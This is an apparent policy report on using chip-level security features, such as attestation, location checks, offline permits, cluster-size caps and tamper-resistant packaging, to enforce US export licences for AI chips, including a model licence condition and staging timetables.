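The other features depend on attestation, though it restricts nothing by itself. A rule written into firmware is useless if the owner can load different firmware. With attestation, the chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with its secret key. A verifier checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Any change to the firmware produces a different fingerprint.

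A chip could also attest to its workload, the computation it performs. AI chips already count clock cycles, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory, so a signed report of those counts would show roughly how much computing a customer did. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a large training run has a recognisable pattern, in which many chips work steadily near their peak rate and exchange data in particular ways. BIS could license a Malaysian cloud company on condition that it report every customer above a set number of operations, and could check those reports without seeing the customers' data.

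The confidential computing feature on Nvidia's H100 already provides much of the hardware for this. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that it did not yet cover work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Designers would also have to combine the counts from thousands of chips into one reliable total.

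A customer can disguise a training run by adding pointless calculations or splitting the work between data centres. Workload reports also cannot identify the customer, which BIS must do to enforce its limit on remote access. The reports would therefore support identity checks on customers but could not replace them.

Chip designers can impose some reporting by contract before any rule requires it. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia now makes "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. This makes a voluntary tool compulsory for an important group of buyers, though the requirement covers location, not workload.

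### Limits on linking chips together

Chips that train a large model together depend on fast links, so limiting those links could block large training runs but leave other uses alone. Kulp and colleagues proposed that manufacturers sell chips in fixed sets, in which the chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. A set of 256 H200s would need about 31 years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, but could still run a trained model for many users.

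An adjustable cap would do the same job with cryptography:

1. Before exchanging data, each chip checks the other's cryptographic identity.
2. Each chip limits the number of others it will communicate with.
3. The chip accepts a new limit only if a regulator or other trusted body has authorised it.
4. The chip checks regularly for a lower limit, and cuts connections if it finds one.

The cap suits a licensing scheme better because BIS could raise it for a buyer with a good record, and the buyer could replace a broken chip without sending back the whole set. CNAS suggests that such limits would let American companies sell high-end chips to partly trusted buyers in countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, where the alternative might be a broad ban.

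The most secure way to enforce a cap on cluster size is for chips to encrypt everything they send one another, so that a chip without the right key cannot join the cluster. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt data travelling between the chip and its server's main processor. It would probably need similar circuits for NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between chips, and adding them would mean changing the silicon. Occasional identity checks would need less new hardware but give weaker protection. Data centre management software can already map a cluster, but the operator may be able to tamper with the software.

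Developers can also adapt their training methods, as DeepSeek did when BIS limited link speeds in 2022. Suppose several fixed sets of chips each train a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, and the link between sets carries one gigabyte per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections they must share total 140 gigabytes and take 140 seconds to send. Sharing them after every 10-second step would leave the chips waiting 93% of the time, but sharing them once every 500 steps would reduce that to less than 3%. Researchers are improving such decentralised methods, so a bandwidth limit that works when BIS grants a licence may stop working during the chip's life.

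An attacker may not have to break every chip, either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a few compromised devices could carry combined results between sets whose other chips are intact. A limit on cluster size also doesn't prevent a military laboratory from running a model that someone else has trained. BIS could reasonably approve more sales in third countries because of a cap, but a cap would be a poor reason to approve a buyer that BIS suspects of military work.

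### One cycle of offline licensing

Offline licensing would let BIS make chips stop working after they have left the United States, which it cannot do under an ordinary export licence. A chip with this feature needs a signed digital permit and has a meter that records how much of the permit it has used. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the most detailed design. For a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur with 1,000 H200s, one cycle would work as follows:

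1. The company sends the regulator each chip's identity number, along with any details the regulator requires, such as its location and use. If the regulator approves, it issues 1,000 permits. Each permit names one chip, carries a serial number, allows a certain number of clock cycles and bears the regulator's signature.
2. When a chip starts, it first confirms that its firmware is genuine. It then checks that the permit names this chip, has a higher serial number than any permit used before, states a sensible allowance and carries a valid signature.
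3. The chip permanently records the serial number, so nobody can use the permit again, and adds the allowance to its meter. It then works normally as the meter counts down.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the company requests new permits. The regulator can first demand an attestation that the chips have used the old ones, which prevents the company from building up a reserve.
5. If the meter reaches zero and the chip finds no new permit, it stops computing and requests one.

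The chips do not need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes delivery on physical media as an alternative, which would suit data centres that isolate their machines for security.

Petrie's sample permit allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H200 about six days. Longer permits mean less paperwork but are worth more to a thief. If a smuggler takes a chip just after the company installs a 90-day permit, the chip works for 90 days, about 8% of a three-year life. A buyer in China would pay far less for that than for a chip that works indefinitely. BIS could therefore approve a sale it would otherwise refuse in a market where chips are likely to be resold, because if it misjudged the buyer, the diverted chips would work for months rather than years.

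The design needs firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that the chip has all three, but doesn't specify how much of the memory is free. Petrie suggests recording used permits in one-time fuses and guesses that tens or hundreds of fuses may be available. If each six-day permit used one fuse, 100 fuses would last 600 days.

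Longer permits would solve only part of this problem. In the simple design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, so each restart uses up another permit. A data centre that restarted its chips weekly would use up 100 fuses in less than two years, however long each permit lasted. Designers could add secure memory that the chip can rewrite, or have it request fresh authorisation at each start, which would complicate the system. BIS should ask designers how much secure memory each chip has before it promises to rely on this feature.

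Commercial products already use parts of the idea. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler than the mining restriction, because the chip does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But within weeks of selling the first restricted card, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the restriction. A similar mistake in signed firmware could remove the restrictions on every chip that had not yet installed a later version.

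### Failed renewals, stolen keys and the fear of a switch

The most likely failure is that a regulator renews permits late, which could stop every chip in an honest company's data centre on the same day. Chips could store spare permits, but a stolen chip with three spare 90-day permits would work for another nine months. Staggered expiry dates and a period of reduced speed before a full stop would limit the damage while giving thieves less extra use than spare permits would. Licence terms should also cover who compensates the buyer if the regulator causes the stoppage.

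Anyone who stole the regulator's private signing key could write valid permits for any chip. The chip designer's firmware key is just as sensitive, because a thief or a bribed employee could use it to sign firmware that ignores permits. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge a permit.

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Congressman Foster (2025) gives a political reason for splitting the key. He would divide it among six countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain, any four of which could issue a permit. If Washington refused to renew a buyer's permits for political reasons, four of the other five countries could still renew them. Buyers would have less to fear from any one government. But any scheme that protects buyers this way also removes the American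 veto, so BIS could no longer enforce an American licence without allied support.

A foreign buyer may still see any permit as a kill switch, although CNAS stresses that offline licensing does not require the ability to shut down a chip at will. The permit expires on a schedule the buyer knows. This difference matters to a company planning next month's work, but much less to a government planning a ten-year investment. BIS could reassure buyers with long-term plans by listing in the export licence the only grounds on which it may refuse to renew the permit.

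### Foster's proposed operating licence

Foster wants Congress to go beyond location checks. According to Bot Mutiny, he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

Foster has pursued the idea since at least May 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described a plan to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting, and noted that the second part would be technically harder. Later that month, Foster explained that the Chip Security Act requires the location checks but only a study of time-limited licences.

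In the version Foster outlined then, a licence would last about six months. Each time the chip started, it would compare the expiry date with a trusted clock, which he says Nvidia's modules already contain. This avoids losing an allowance at every restart. But if the chip checks only when it starts, an owner who never switches it off can keep using it after the licence expires, so the firmware would also need to check at regular intervals.

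Foster also worried about a debugging mode, mentioned in Nvidia's public documents, that appears to bypass the check for genuine firmware. Exported chips would have to lack this mode, because an owner could use it to avoid the licence entirely.

Besides stopping smugglers, he wants operators of large clusters to report what they are doing when they renew their licences, and he used Elon Musk as an example of someone who might refuse. That suggests American operators would need licences too, which would require new legislation and would probably meet much stronger resistance than a condition on exports. It is unclear from press accounts of the 2027 plan who would issue the licences or which chips would need them. Designers of export conditions should treat the bill as a possible future requirement and choose a permit format that could also meet it.

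### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant packaging

All of these features work only if the owner cannot read the chip's keys or alter its meter. CNAS warns that the H100's protections do not hold against an attacker with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler's customer has. The tools for such attacks, including electron microscopes and ion beams that can alter a finished chip, are also getting cheaper.

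An attack on tamper-evident packaging leaves marks that an inspector can find quickly, but the packaging does not stop the attack. It therefore deters owners who fear discovery. A cloud company that wants to keep buying American chips has a strong reason not to break a seal if inspectors visit, but a laboratory in China that bought its chips from smugglers has none. Tamper-resistant packaging makes an attack harder, so it can protect even a chip that is never inspected.

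A more active enclosure would detect an attack and respond to it. Sensors monitor the electrical properties of a mesh around the chip, and if someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the enclosure erases the keys the chip needs to start. It can also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Researchers have proposed a thin layer of reactive metal that would burn the circuits. A battery can keep the sensors working during shipping. Another design needs no battery because the chip derives its key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the key.

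Manufacturers already sell small security devices that erase their keys when someone opens them. AI chips are harder to enclose because technicians need to repair them and because they produce hundreds of watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving a path for probes. If false alarms permanently disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose ten a year and might have to restart a training run each time. BIS could start with enclosures that only record an alarm, and require permanent disabling once data from real use shows that false alarms are rare.

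Packaging can work against smugglers if breaking it costs more than they earn. In the smuggling deal for 2,400 H100s, the buyer agreed to pay $50,000 per chip, including the servers. If the ordinary price was about $25,000 per chip, as rebuilding.tech assumes, the smuggler's margin was at most about $25,000. Having to spend $1,000 per chip to break the packaging would hardly affect the trade, while having to spend $30,000 would end it. Under rebuilding.tech's draft rule, the security features of a certified chip would have to be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and costly to circumvent, for example because the time or cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. A software flaw allows a much cheaper attack, because once one person has found it, others can use it almost for free.

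Someone may also break secure hardware years after BIS has approved it. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but not a weakness in the silicon or the enclosure. BIS could then stop further exports, but the chips already abroad would stay vulnerable until they wore out or became obsolete.

This risk underlies a disagreement about exports to China. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) lists easier licences for lower-risk Chinese customers among the rewards that could persuade companies to develop security features. rebuilding.tech opposes sending even certified chips to China, because a state could put great resources into breaking them. Its position is more convincing for the best chips. A Chinese laboratory could work on a chip for years without fear of inspection, and one success might unlock thousands of other chips.

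### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would let regulators change a chip's rules after export without changing the hardware. Petrie and colleagues describe it in the main study, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller computer called a guarantee processor.

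All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could examine and encrypt the data, and sign statements about the work, for example that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations. It could also block work that broke a rule. To keep the rules current, it might require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if the owner did not install one. A separate circuit would detect tampering, so nobody could trigger the destructive response remotely through the guarantee processor.

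BIS could then start a licence with a limit of 256 linked chips and later replace that limit with one on total training computation, just by issuing a new signed rule. With the simpler features, this change might have to wait for the next generation of chips.

Much depends on who may change the rules a chip enforces. Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from the owner alone to a group of states acting together. If BIS alone held that power, a buyer could not know in 2027 what its chips would allow in 2029. This is a stronger version of the objection to permits. The proposal includes irrevocably allowed workloads, which no later rule could block. Buyers would accept a licence much more readily if it guaranteed a hospital's or bank's ordinary work in this way.

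The design would also have to be open for every party to inspect, and secure against a hostile state. Nvidia publishes little about its chips' security, so openness alone would be a large change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions that need less redesign, including retrofitting hardware, changing firmware and repurposing the network controller that connects the chip to others. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to support simpler rules and offer weaker security. They think the main components could arrive "in the coming years", which is too vague for a licence deadline.

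### How soon the features could be ready

Published estimates give only the length of the work, so the right-hand column shows when each job would end if companies started in January 2027.

| Work | Estimate | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware, proof of concept (Petrie) | 3 months | April 2027 |
| Offline licensing in firmware, more robust version (Petrie) | 6 months | July 2027 |
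| Offline licensing in firmware, deployed on chips (Petrie) | 12 months | January 2028 |
| Hardened security hardware, including tamper protection (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Offline licensing in more secure hardware (Petrie) | 2 to 4 years | January 2029 to January 2031 |

Petrie calls the firmware figures rough because chip designers keep the necessary details private. His hardware estimate comes from earlier work, so its closeness to the CNAS figure is not independent confirmation. CNAS also assumes a serious effort by leading companies and gives 18 months as the fastest case. It warns that development will most likely take years, which is a safer basis for planning.

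There are no comparable estimates for bandwidth limits or cluster-wide attestation. If these features need encryption circuits on every link between chips, they will have to wait for a new chip design. Under the rebuilding.tech proposal, features that restrict use would count towards certification starting ten months after the proposed rule appeared. That looks realistic for firmware permits but not for features that need new silicon.

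Costs are even less certain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* calls it plausible that security features would add only a small percentage to the price of a leading chip, because the chips are already so expensive. That estimate excludes the costs of repairs inside sealed enclosures, idle chips and lost sales, which could easily exceed the cost of the parts.

Delay also has a drawback, because companies keep selling chips without these features. Firmware permits would help, since designers could add them to some chips already in use. Petrie's permits would also keep the same format when more secure hardware arrived, so BIS could build and test its system for issuing them before the hardware was ready. Until then, BIS should rely on firmware permits only for buyers who have something to lose if an inspector finds they have tampered with a chip.

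## Choosing the form of licence and writing its conditions

A requirement for the same location check could take five legal forms. BIS could make the check a condition of an individual licence, review licence applications more leniently for chips that have it, write it into a licence exception or require it of validated end users. Congress could also require it by law on every exported chip. The form determines who does the work, how long the requirement is likely to last and what a chipmaker gains by meeting it.

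| Form | Who bears the burden | How fast BIS can change it | Incentive for a chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on an individual licence | The exporter and buyer named in the licence | At once for new licences, one by one for existing ones | Weak, because other companies rarely see the terms |
| Softer review policy | Any exporter that wants the softer review | On publishing a rule, for later decisions | Moderate: a better chance of approval |
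| Licence exception | The exporter, which judges its own eligibility | On publishing a rule, for later shipments | Strong: no application and no wait |
| Validated end-user status | The buyer, with help from its government | By letter, buyer by buyer | Moderate: access to large, repeat customers |
| Legal mandate | The chip designer | Only within limits that Congress sets | Strong pressure to comply, no reward for doing more |

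### Licence conditions and softer review

A licence condition is the quickest of these to write. BIS can require a location check in the next licence it grants without changing the regulations, and can word the condition for one buyer and one site, which suits a trial. But the government normally keeps licence terms confidential. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had to use a special power under the Export Control Reform Act to release figures on chip licences in November 2026. Engineers cannot design a chip for conditions they have never seen, so BIS should publish the standard wording it intends to use.

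A softer review policy puts the offer in the regulations, where every chipmaker can read it. To use invented sales figures, if a company expects to apply for $500 million of sales to Malaysian buyers and the feature raises the share that BIS approves from 60% to 80%, its expected sales rise by $100 million. Avellar estimates that the firmware would cost up to $1 million, so even a far smaller gain would repay the work, and the engineering cost is unlikely to deter companies. They have more reason to doubt that BIS will approve more sales, since under case-by-case review officials commit only to considering the application. A presumption of approval would be worth more, because BIS would then need a reason to refuse.

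### Exceptions and mandates

A licence exception benefits a chipmaker most, but BIS gives up its chance to examine the buyer before the export. Notified Advanced Computing, an exception from October 2023, kept part of that chance. It covered certain chips just below the main thresholds and required sellers to notify BIS, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS could ask sellers to include proof of a working location check in a similar notice.

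Exceptions can also end suddenly. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule deleted several that the AI Diffusion Rule had created 22 months earlier and kept one, for chip manufacturing. A chipmaker that had designed a product to qualify for one of the deleted exceptions would have lost the benefit on the day the rule took effect.

A mandate such as the Chip Security Act would be much harder for a new administration to drop than the other forms, and only a mandate would reach chips that need no licence. But BIS would lose the power to reward a chipmaker whose feature was better than the law required. If Congress wrote the technical test into the statute, an outdated test could stay in force for years, so the law should set the goal and let BIS update the test.

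### The 2024 programme for data centres

Validated end-user status moves most of the work to the buyer, who files one application so that sellers don't need individual licences, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *US government eases export control restrictions for AI chips*.

BIS already had a programme of this kind for India and China. In October 2024 it added one for data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, apart from those under a US arms embargo. The rule, in the Federal Register (2024), asks an operator to supply, among other things:

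- a list of current and potential customers, and of any dealings with parties on US restricted lists;
- a description of the guards, monitoring and access rules at every site that will hold the chips;
- a cybersecurity plan that follows the relevant US government standards, with plans for logging, staff security and incident reports;
- an account of how much computing power each use requires;
- a plan to keep prohibited technology and suppliers out of the data centre.

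The operator's government must also assure the United States that the operator will use the technology safely and securely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, chaired by Commerce, decides on the application.

BIS then sends an approval letter with conditions that suit the risk. The rule's examples include inspections by American officials and a limit on the computing power the operator provides to countries of concern. BIS applied the idea of such a limit much more widely two years later. Every January and July, the operator reports its stock of chips, when they arrived, how they are used and who the customers are. It may move chips within the country only between its own approved sites. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status.

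The rule's security measures do not include a feature on the chip itself, so the accuracy of the stock report depends on the operator's honesty. An operator could use replica servers to support a false report. A location check would be easy to add, because the operator could attach signed results to the stock report it already files twice a year.

This form also gives BIS lasting leverage over the buyer, because an operator that expects to buy the next generation of chips has a reason to comply for as long as it keeps buying. But the preparation is worthwhile only for an operator with large plans, and BIS expected only ten applications. The original programme had little time to show results, because the AI Diffusion Rule reworked it into universal and national validated end user authorisations three months later.

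The 2024 rule could cause trouble for a staged scheme because, under a provision near its end, the conditions on chips already delivered to the operator's country lapse if the chips stop needing a licence for that country. Part 750 of the EAR has a similar provision for individual licences. If BIS rewarded Malaysia for a good record by dropping the licence requirement for chips sent there, location checks on chips already in the country would become voluntary that day. BIS could avoid this by instead moving secured chips to a licence exception whose terms include the check.

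### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The closest precedent for a staged scheme is the January 2026 rule, which allowed case-by-case review of H200-class chip sales to China and Macau if exporters met a set of conditions. The right-hand column of the table below shows how BIS might verify each condition.

| Subject | What the Bureau of Industry and Security requires | What BIS could check it against |
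|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Laboratory results |
| Volume | Exports of a model to China and Macau of no more than 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States | Sales and customs records |
| American supply | No delay to American orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Customers' complaints and foundries' order books |
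| Customers | No military or other prohibited users, a screening procedure, and a list of remote users from China and seven other places | Very little once the chips are in China |
| Trained models | No transfer of model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, if the buyer rents out computing power | Very little |
| Site | A description of physical security | Inspections, if Beijing agrees |
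| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | The laboratory's certificate |

The volume limit is cumulative from the date the model first went on sale. If American customers had bought 1.8 million H200s, Nvidia could send a total of 900,000 to China, plus one more for every two additional chips it sold in the US. The limit therefore rises over time, but slowly once American buyers move on to newer chips.

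The testing laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses its own sample and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

None of the rule's nine certifications requires a security feature on the chip. The laboratory would be a convenient place to test such a feature, since the chips have to go there anyway. A sample is enough to test firmware, and also to measure performance, because chips of one model are alike. But the designer would still have to supply every chip's identity for the location register.

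BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications it expected each year would take applicants 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That is too little time to document a buyer's customer screening, remote users and site security. A scheme that depends on technical evidence needs a realistic estimate of how long applicants will take to prepare it and officials will take to read it.

### The administration's reasons and the 25% charge

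In the rule's preamble, BIS says the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, and protect foundry capacity for American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change in January, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The H200 was by then a generation old, so the administration could argue that selling a limited number would preserve the American lead.

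That reasoning supports limiting the speed and volume of exports. It is a much weaker case for trusting the buyer, because a military laboratory would benefit from an H200 no matter how many more chips American companies owned.

The government also collects its 25% tariff when the chips enter the country for testing. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* calculates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, which matches a charge of $7,500 on each of 900,000 chips priced at $30,000. IAPS doubts that this workaround for the ban on export taxes would survive in court, but notes that Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue.

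The charge does nothing to show where a chip is or who is using it. It could raise at most more than 90 times the annual export enforcement budget that CNAS cited in 2025, but tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, not BIS. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is awkward for an agency that has to decide whether a buyer is safe.

### Promises that BIS cannot check

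IAPS summarises the January rule as "tough guidelines, weak enforcement". An American customer whose order is late might complain to BIS, but it would have to show that exports to China caused the delay. A foundry has no such reason to report how it divides its capacity. BIS would need the foundry's order books and internal messages to test the exporter's claim.

The promises about what happens in China are weaker still. BIS might never learn that a buyer had given a prohibited user access to its chips or passed on a trained model's weights, because both happen over a network that American officials cannot see. Even if BIS did find out, it could do little, because the H200 has no kill switch and a company that has received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not care whether it can buy more.

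IAPS is right about these promises, but its criticism does not apply to every condition, since an auditor can compare two sales totals and a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. IAPS also estimates the initial volume limit at 900,000 H200-equivalents and argues that this equals about two years of Chinese production. The production estimates it cites range from 227,400 to 606,400 a year, so the limit could equal anywhere from one and a half to four years of production.

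Security features would solve only part of the problem, because even with signed workload reports, BIS could not tell whether a Chinese buyer had kept its promise about customers. BIS should therefore either refuse such sales or approve them on the assumption that prohibited users may get access.

### The approvals and the missing shipments

BIS approved about a quarter of the AI chips that companies asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, and J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that the approvals were spread over 21 applications.

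Several of the approvals were for 75,000 chips, which looks like a standard allotment. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia could sell that many to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell the same number to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Used together at ordinary efficiency, 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. They have about 99 times the computing power that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

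BIS can check some licence conditions by counting, which makes them different from promises. For example, AMD's four allotments total 300,000 chips. Under the 50% limit, AMD could ship them all only if it had already shipped at least 600,000 of the same model for use in the United States. Officials could check this in an afternoon with AMD's sales records.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Being on that list does not determine whether a company may buy under the January rule, which relies on the EAR's separate definition of a military end user. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications depended on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. Its evidence is public reports about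 the firms, which justify an investigation but do not prove that the firms diverted anything. A licence condition should in any case bind every company that handles the chips, including intermediaries.

BIS's tables of 11 May 2026 list the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". The rule accepts a commitment to provide the certifications before export, so a licence could be approved before the chips had passed their test. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July, and Kessler told the House committee that month that there had been "very few".

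China's own import rules were part of the reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had let in the first H200s under import licences but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. The January rule does little to help companies place those chips, because it keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China and Macau. A company that obeyed both governments might have nowhere to put them except Hong Kong, which counts as part of China under the EAR. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

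With so few deliveries, the January conditions have barely been tested in practice. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to the summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The sources are anonymous, and the Commerce Department points to the extra security requirements that applicants had to meet. But if the account is accurate, case-by-case review can become lenient without any change in the rule. Officials under pressure would find it harder to overlook a chip's failure on a numerical test than to accept a vague description of "rigorous" customer screening.

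### Which form fits which buyer

The two precedents point to different forms for different buyers. An operator that plans to buy tens of thousands of chips over several years can justify the work of becoming a validated end user, and BIS can use the operator's future orders as leverage. A company that buys a few thousand chips once is better suited to an individual licence. BIS should publish one technical standard for both and refer to it in every licence and approval letter, so that a chipmaker has to build the feature only once.

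BIS should pair the standard with a softer review policy in countries where its main worry is diversion. It should not offer a licence exception until independent testers have tried and failed to fake the location check, because under an exception BIS would not examine the buyer first.

### A model licence condition

The following illustrative condition does not come from any BIS licence, and its numbers would need testing. It assumes that a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, with no Chinese owner, is buying 3,000 H200s in three lots of 1,000.

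1. Feature: Every chip must run firmware that answers location challenges with a key unique to that chip. The firmware must not let any outside party stop the chip or read the data on it.
2. Test: Before each lot leaves, a laboratory that BIS has approved must test the firmware on a sample of its own choosing and try to fake a reply. The designer must register every chip's identity. Each chip must pass a location check within 14 days of delivery and at least once every seven days after that. It passes if the fastest of 20 replies reaches a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds.
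3. Evidence: The server's operator, which must be independent of the exporter and the buyer, must sign a record of each check. The record must give the chip's identity, its firmware version and the fastest reply time. The operator must keep it for five years and show it to BIS on request.
4. Reporting duty: The buyer must send BIS a list of its chips every six months, and name every customer that has used more than 64 of them at once. It must report within five working days any chip that has gone 30 days without passing a check. It must get BIS's permission before it sells a chip or moves one to another site.
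5. Consequence of failure: The exporter must hold the next lot if more than 1% of the delivered chips have gone 30 days without passing and the buyer cannot show them to an inspector within a further 14 days. Days when the trusted server was out of service do not count. BIS may revoke the licence if the buyer moves chips without permission or submits false evidence.

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 km from the server. No country under a US arms embargo is that close to Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest part of China is about 1,900 km away. The check cannot prove that the chip is still in Malaysia, because Singapore is also within that distance. Inspectors would have to use the six-monthly list to find a chip that had been moved there.

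The 1% limit leaves room for ordinary breakdowns. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate Avellar cites, a company with 3,000 chips would replace about 14 a year, while the limit would allow 30 to be missing at one time. A thief could stay below the limit by taking a few chips at a time, but the buyer would still have to report each missing chip.

Splitting the order into lots partly answers IAPS's objection about leverage. A buyer that diverted the first 1,000 chips would lose the other 2,000. It might still divert them, since a smuggler's margin of up to $25,000 per chip would bring a profit of up to $25 million on the first lot. After the third lot, BIS would have nothing left to withhold under this licence, so smaller lots would not help with a buyer that never intended to order again. BIS should inspect such a buyer's site before the first delivery and again soon after the last.

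## Setting the stages and deadlines

A location check needs only new firmware, so BIS could start using a licence condition like the one above within months. Tamper-resistant packaging and encrypted links between chips need new hardware, which will take years. If every feature had the same deadline, BIS would have to leave out the stronger features or let companies export unprotected chips until the hardware arrived. Staging avoids that choice by giving each feature its own start date.

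The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of the annual defence bill, contains the timetable most likely to become law. The 2026 versions of the Act would make BIS require a first security mechanism within a year of enactment, and would allow but not oblige it to require stronger ones later.

### Why hardware takes longer than firmware

A chip designer can send one firmware update to chips all over the world and correct any mistake with another. Changing a circuit after the final layout has gone to the foundry requires a new layout, new test chips and another production run. If BIS asked for encrypted links in March 2027 and a designer had finished designing its next chip in January, that chip would go on sale without them. The designer might then sell it for two years before a successor could comply.

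Staging also gives testers time to find weaknesses before much depends on a feature. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which differ in how hard a chip's owner is likely to attack the chip. BIS could therefore use a new feature with fairly trustworthy buyers first, then fix any flaws that turn up before relying on it elsewhere.

### The CNAS sequence

In January 2024, CNAS proposed three steps:

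1. Designers send exported chips a firmware update with an early form of operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.
2. Designers make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time.
3. Later generations of chips move towards full tamper-proofing, so that BIS depends less on inspections.

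The steps have no dates, only the estimate that hardened hardware would take 18 months to four years. CNAS relies on testing to decide when to move to the next step. It wants the government to hire "red teams" (testers who act as attackers) and pay outsiders who report flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security hardware on current chips. The prize would be a cheap way to find out how far BIS can rely on chips that companies already export.

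Under what CNAS calls advance export market commitments, the Commerce Department would promise access to foreign buyers, for example by not extending the controls to new countries, if companies built a specified set of features. These commitments are modelled on a type of vaccine contract in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it.

This would cost the government no money, but the promise is weaker than a vaccine contract. A vaccine maker can sue a government that breaks its contract, whereas BIS can rewrite an export rule in a week. BIS also has less left to promise because it extended its licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026.

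CNAS also points out that BIS could require the hardware for a feature early and activate it only if the risk grew. That would save years in an emergency, but buyers would be right to worry about a dormant function that the US government could switch on. This approach suits a tamper sensor, which restricts nothing, much better than an operating licence.

### The Institute for Progress timetable

In 2025, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed dates for a similar idea in the proposal on rebuilding.tech. The proposal would have changed the AI Diffusion Rule's Low Processing Performance exception, which let companies in many countries each receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, the limit would have fallen to about 200, except for chips with a new "High Security" certificate, which would have kept the old limit.

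The certificate would become available in two stages, counted from the day BIS published the rule. After 60 days, BIS would accept chips whose location it could check regularly, for example once a month. After ten months, it would also accept chips with features that make them much less useful for prohibited work. If BIS published the rule on 1 January 2027, the stages would begin in early March and at the start of November.

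Sixty days is far too short to develop and test new firmware, but this matters less than it seems because the dates are when BIS starts to accept applications, and a company that is late can still sell up to the lower limit. It would lose sales of up to 1,500 chips per buyer per year, worth $37.5 million at the proposal's price of $25,000 each. If a feature turned out to be easy to break, exports would be no freer than before the change.

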